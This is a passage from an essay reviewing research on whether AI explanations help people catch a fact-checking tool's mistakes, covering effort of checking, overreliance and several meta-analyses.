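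Fok and Weld go further and argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to the AI's reasoning. An invented rationale that points to the right official list is more useful than an accurate account of how the model weighed each word. They accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI system over time. This seems right, and it helps explain why professional fact-checkers, who use the same tools repeatedly, might want both kinds of explanation.

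The account fits the cases fairly well. Wikipedia passages gave people more to check than ChatGPT's rationales did, and produced a wider gap between how often they accepted right verdicts and how often they accepted wrong ones. Warren and colleagues tested explanations of certainty that described phrases that had affected the model. Knowing those phrases is a poor way to check a claim, and the explanations did not measurably improve decisions.

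Two results are harder to explain. Crowdworkers using the dashboard did better than the tool alone or crowdworkers without it, but that figure includes people who saw only a verdict, so checkable explanations can't be the reason. The crowdworkers probably relied on what they knew about clear-cut stories. People who read the Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time, compared with 78% for ChatGPT, even though the passages were meant to let them check.

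Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree, so they could reply that ten passages are slow to read. But without an independent measure of how hard checking is, one could explain any disappointing result after the fact by saying that checking was too hard.

### What checking costs

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the difficulty directly. They treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking, and the reward for being right, against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. On this view, explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task alone.

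Five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI tested when explanations reduce overreliance. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes but reduced overreliance on harder ones, where following a drawn path saved much more work. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

The more often a tool is right, the less a user gains by checking its answers. Suppose a right decision is worth £1 to the user and a check always reveals the truth. If the tool is right 80% of the time, checking raises the user's expected reward from 80p to £1, so it is worth at most 20p of effort. Checking is worth at most 50p if the tool is right half the time, and at most 5p if it is right 95% of the time.

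A more reliable tool gives its users less reason to check its answers, so they may accept a larger share of its remaining mistakes. This would look like worsening overreliance in the tables above, even if users were behaving sensibly.

Fok and Weld address this problem by separating two meanings of appropriate reliance. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person followed whichever party was more likely to be right, given what they could know at the time. For example, if an unsure person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is a good strategy even when that answer turns out to be wrong.

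All the acceptance figures in the tables judge people's choices by whether the AI was right in each case. Judged by ChatGPT's overall accuracy instead, many of the people who accepted its wrong rationales made a reasonable choice, since ChatGPT was right 78% of the time and people who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. But the people who accepted the rationales weren't told how accurate ChatGPT was, so some of them may have made the right choice by luck.

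The effort of checking explains the pattern of clicks well. People opened documents on the same screen far more often than they clicked on links to other websites, and those who had an explanation to read opened fewer documents, as one would expect if they saw the explanation as an easier substitute.

It also helps explain an awkward result about cognitive forcing, the techniques that slow people down. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which these techniques reduced reliance on both wrong and right predictions, and people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The techniques make it harder to accept an answer quickly, but they don't make the answer easier to check.

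Other evidence fits less well. Warren and colleagues paid all participants the same amount whatever they decided, yet most still opened all 16 documents. People evidently check for reasons other than money, such as curiosity or wanting to do the job properly. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that such motives matter but did not study them.

Cau and Spano (2025) measured people's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was both wrong and unsure, explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among those with a high one. This result is harder to explain, because effortful thinking should be less of a burden for people who enjoy it, so one might expect explanations to help them most. Perhaps they are also better at finding reasons why a bad explanation could be right.

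Maze tasks also lack much of what makes fact-checking difficult. Everyone recognises a valid path, and nobody has a political interest in where it leads. Checking a reply from Grok takes a Democrat no more effort than checking the same reply from Perplexity, but Renault and colleagues found that people's politics affected their response to a fact check only when they knew it came from Grok.

### What larger reviews found

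Seven cases can't show whether explanations usually help, so it is useful to compare them with three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. None is specific to fact-checking. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of whether AI explanations improve classification decisions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) covered 90 studies of explanations and trust.

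| Review | Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI, against the better of the person and the AI | −0.23 |
| Haag | AI with explanations, against no help | +0.52 |
| Haag | AI with explanations, against AI without them | +0.09 |
| Atf and Lewis | Correlation between explainability and trust | About 0.2 |

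The first four figures are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.09 is tiny. About 52 or 53% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would do better than one who saw only the AI's answers. Even this may be an overestimate, because the effect was largest (0.28) in the studies with the highest risk of bias and only 0.05, and not significant, in those with the lowest. An earlier review by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, covered nine articles and, according to Haag, also found a small effect that was not significant.

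As in the cases, most of the benefit in these results comes from the AI's answer. But Haag included only three types of explanation: those showing which features influenced the answer, those showing similar examples, and those showing what would have changed the answer. The first type includes highlights, but the review largely excludes written rationales and source documents, which matter most in fact-checking.

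A correlation of 0.2 means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust, so it isn't surprising that trust rose with Schmitt and colleagues' explanations, fell with Seo and colleagues' charts and did not change significantly in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that researchers give explanations and confidence scores less attention goes too far for fact-checking. Their meta-analysis found that neither feature significantly affected how well people and AI performed together, but a meta-analysis of accuracy would miss the effect that Si and colleagues found. In their experiment, rationales and Wikipedia passages led to almost the same accuracy, but people accepted wrong verdicts at very different rates.

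The results did depend on who was better at the task. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

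They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That is plausible for the bird task, but the same pattern can appear without any difference in judgement. In the calculation based on Si and colleagues' rates, when the tool was right half the time, people with the Wikipedia passages did about 12 points better than people who saw only the claim and 17 points better than the tool. When the tool was right 80% of the time, they did 6 points worse than the tool. The calculation kept their rates of accepting right and wrong verdicts the same and changed only how often the tool was right.
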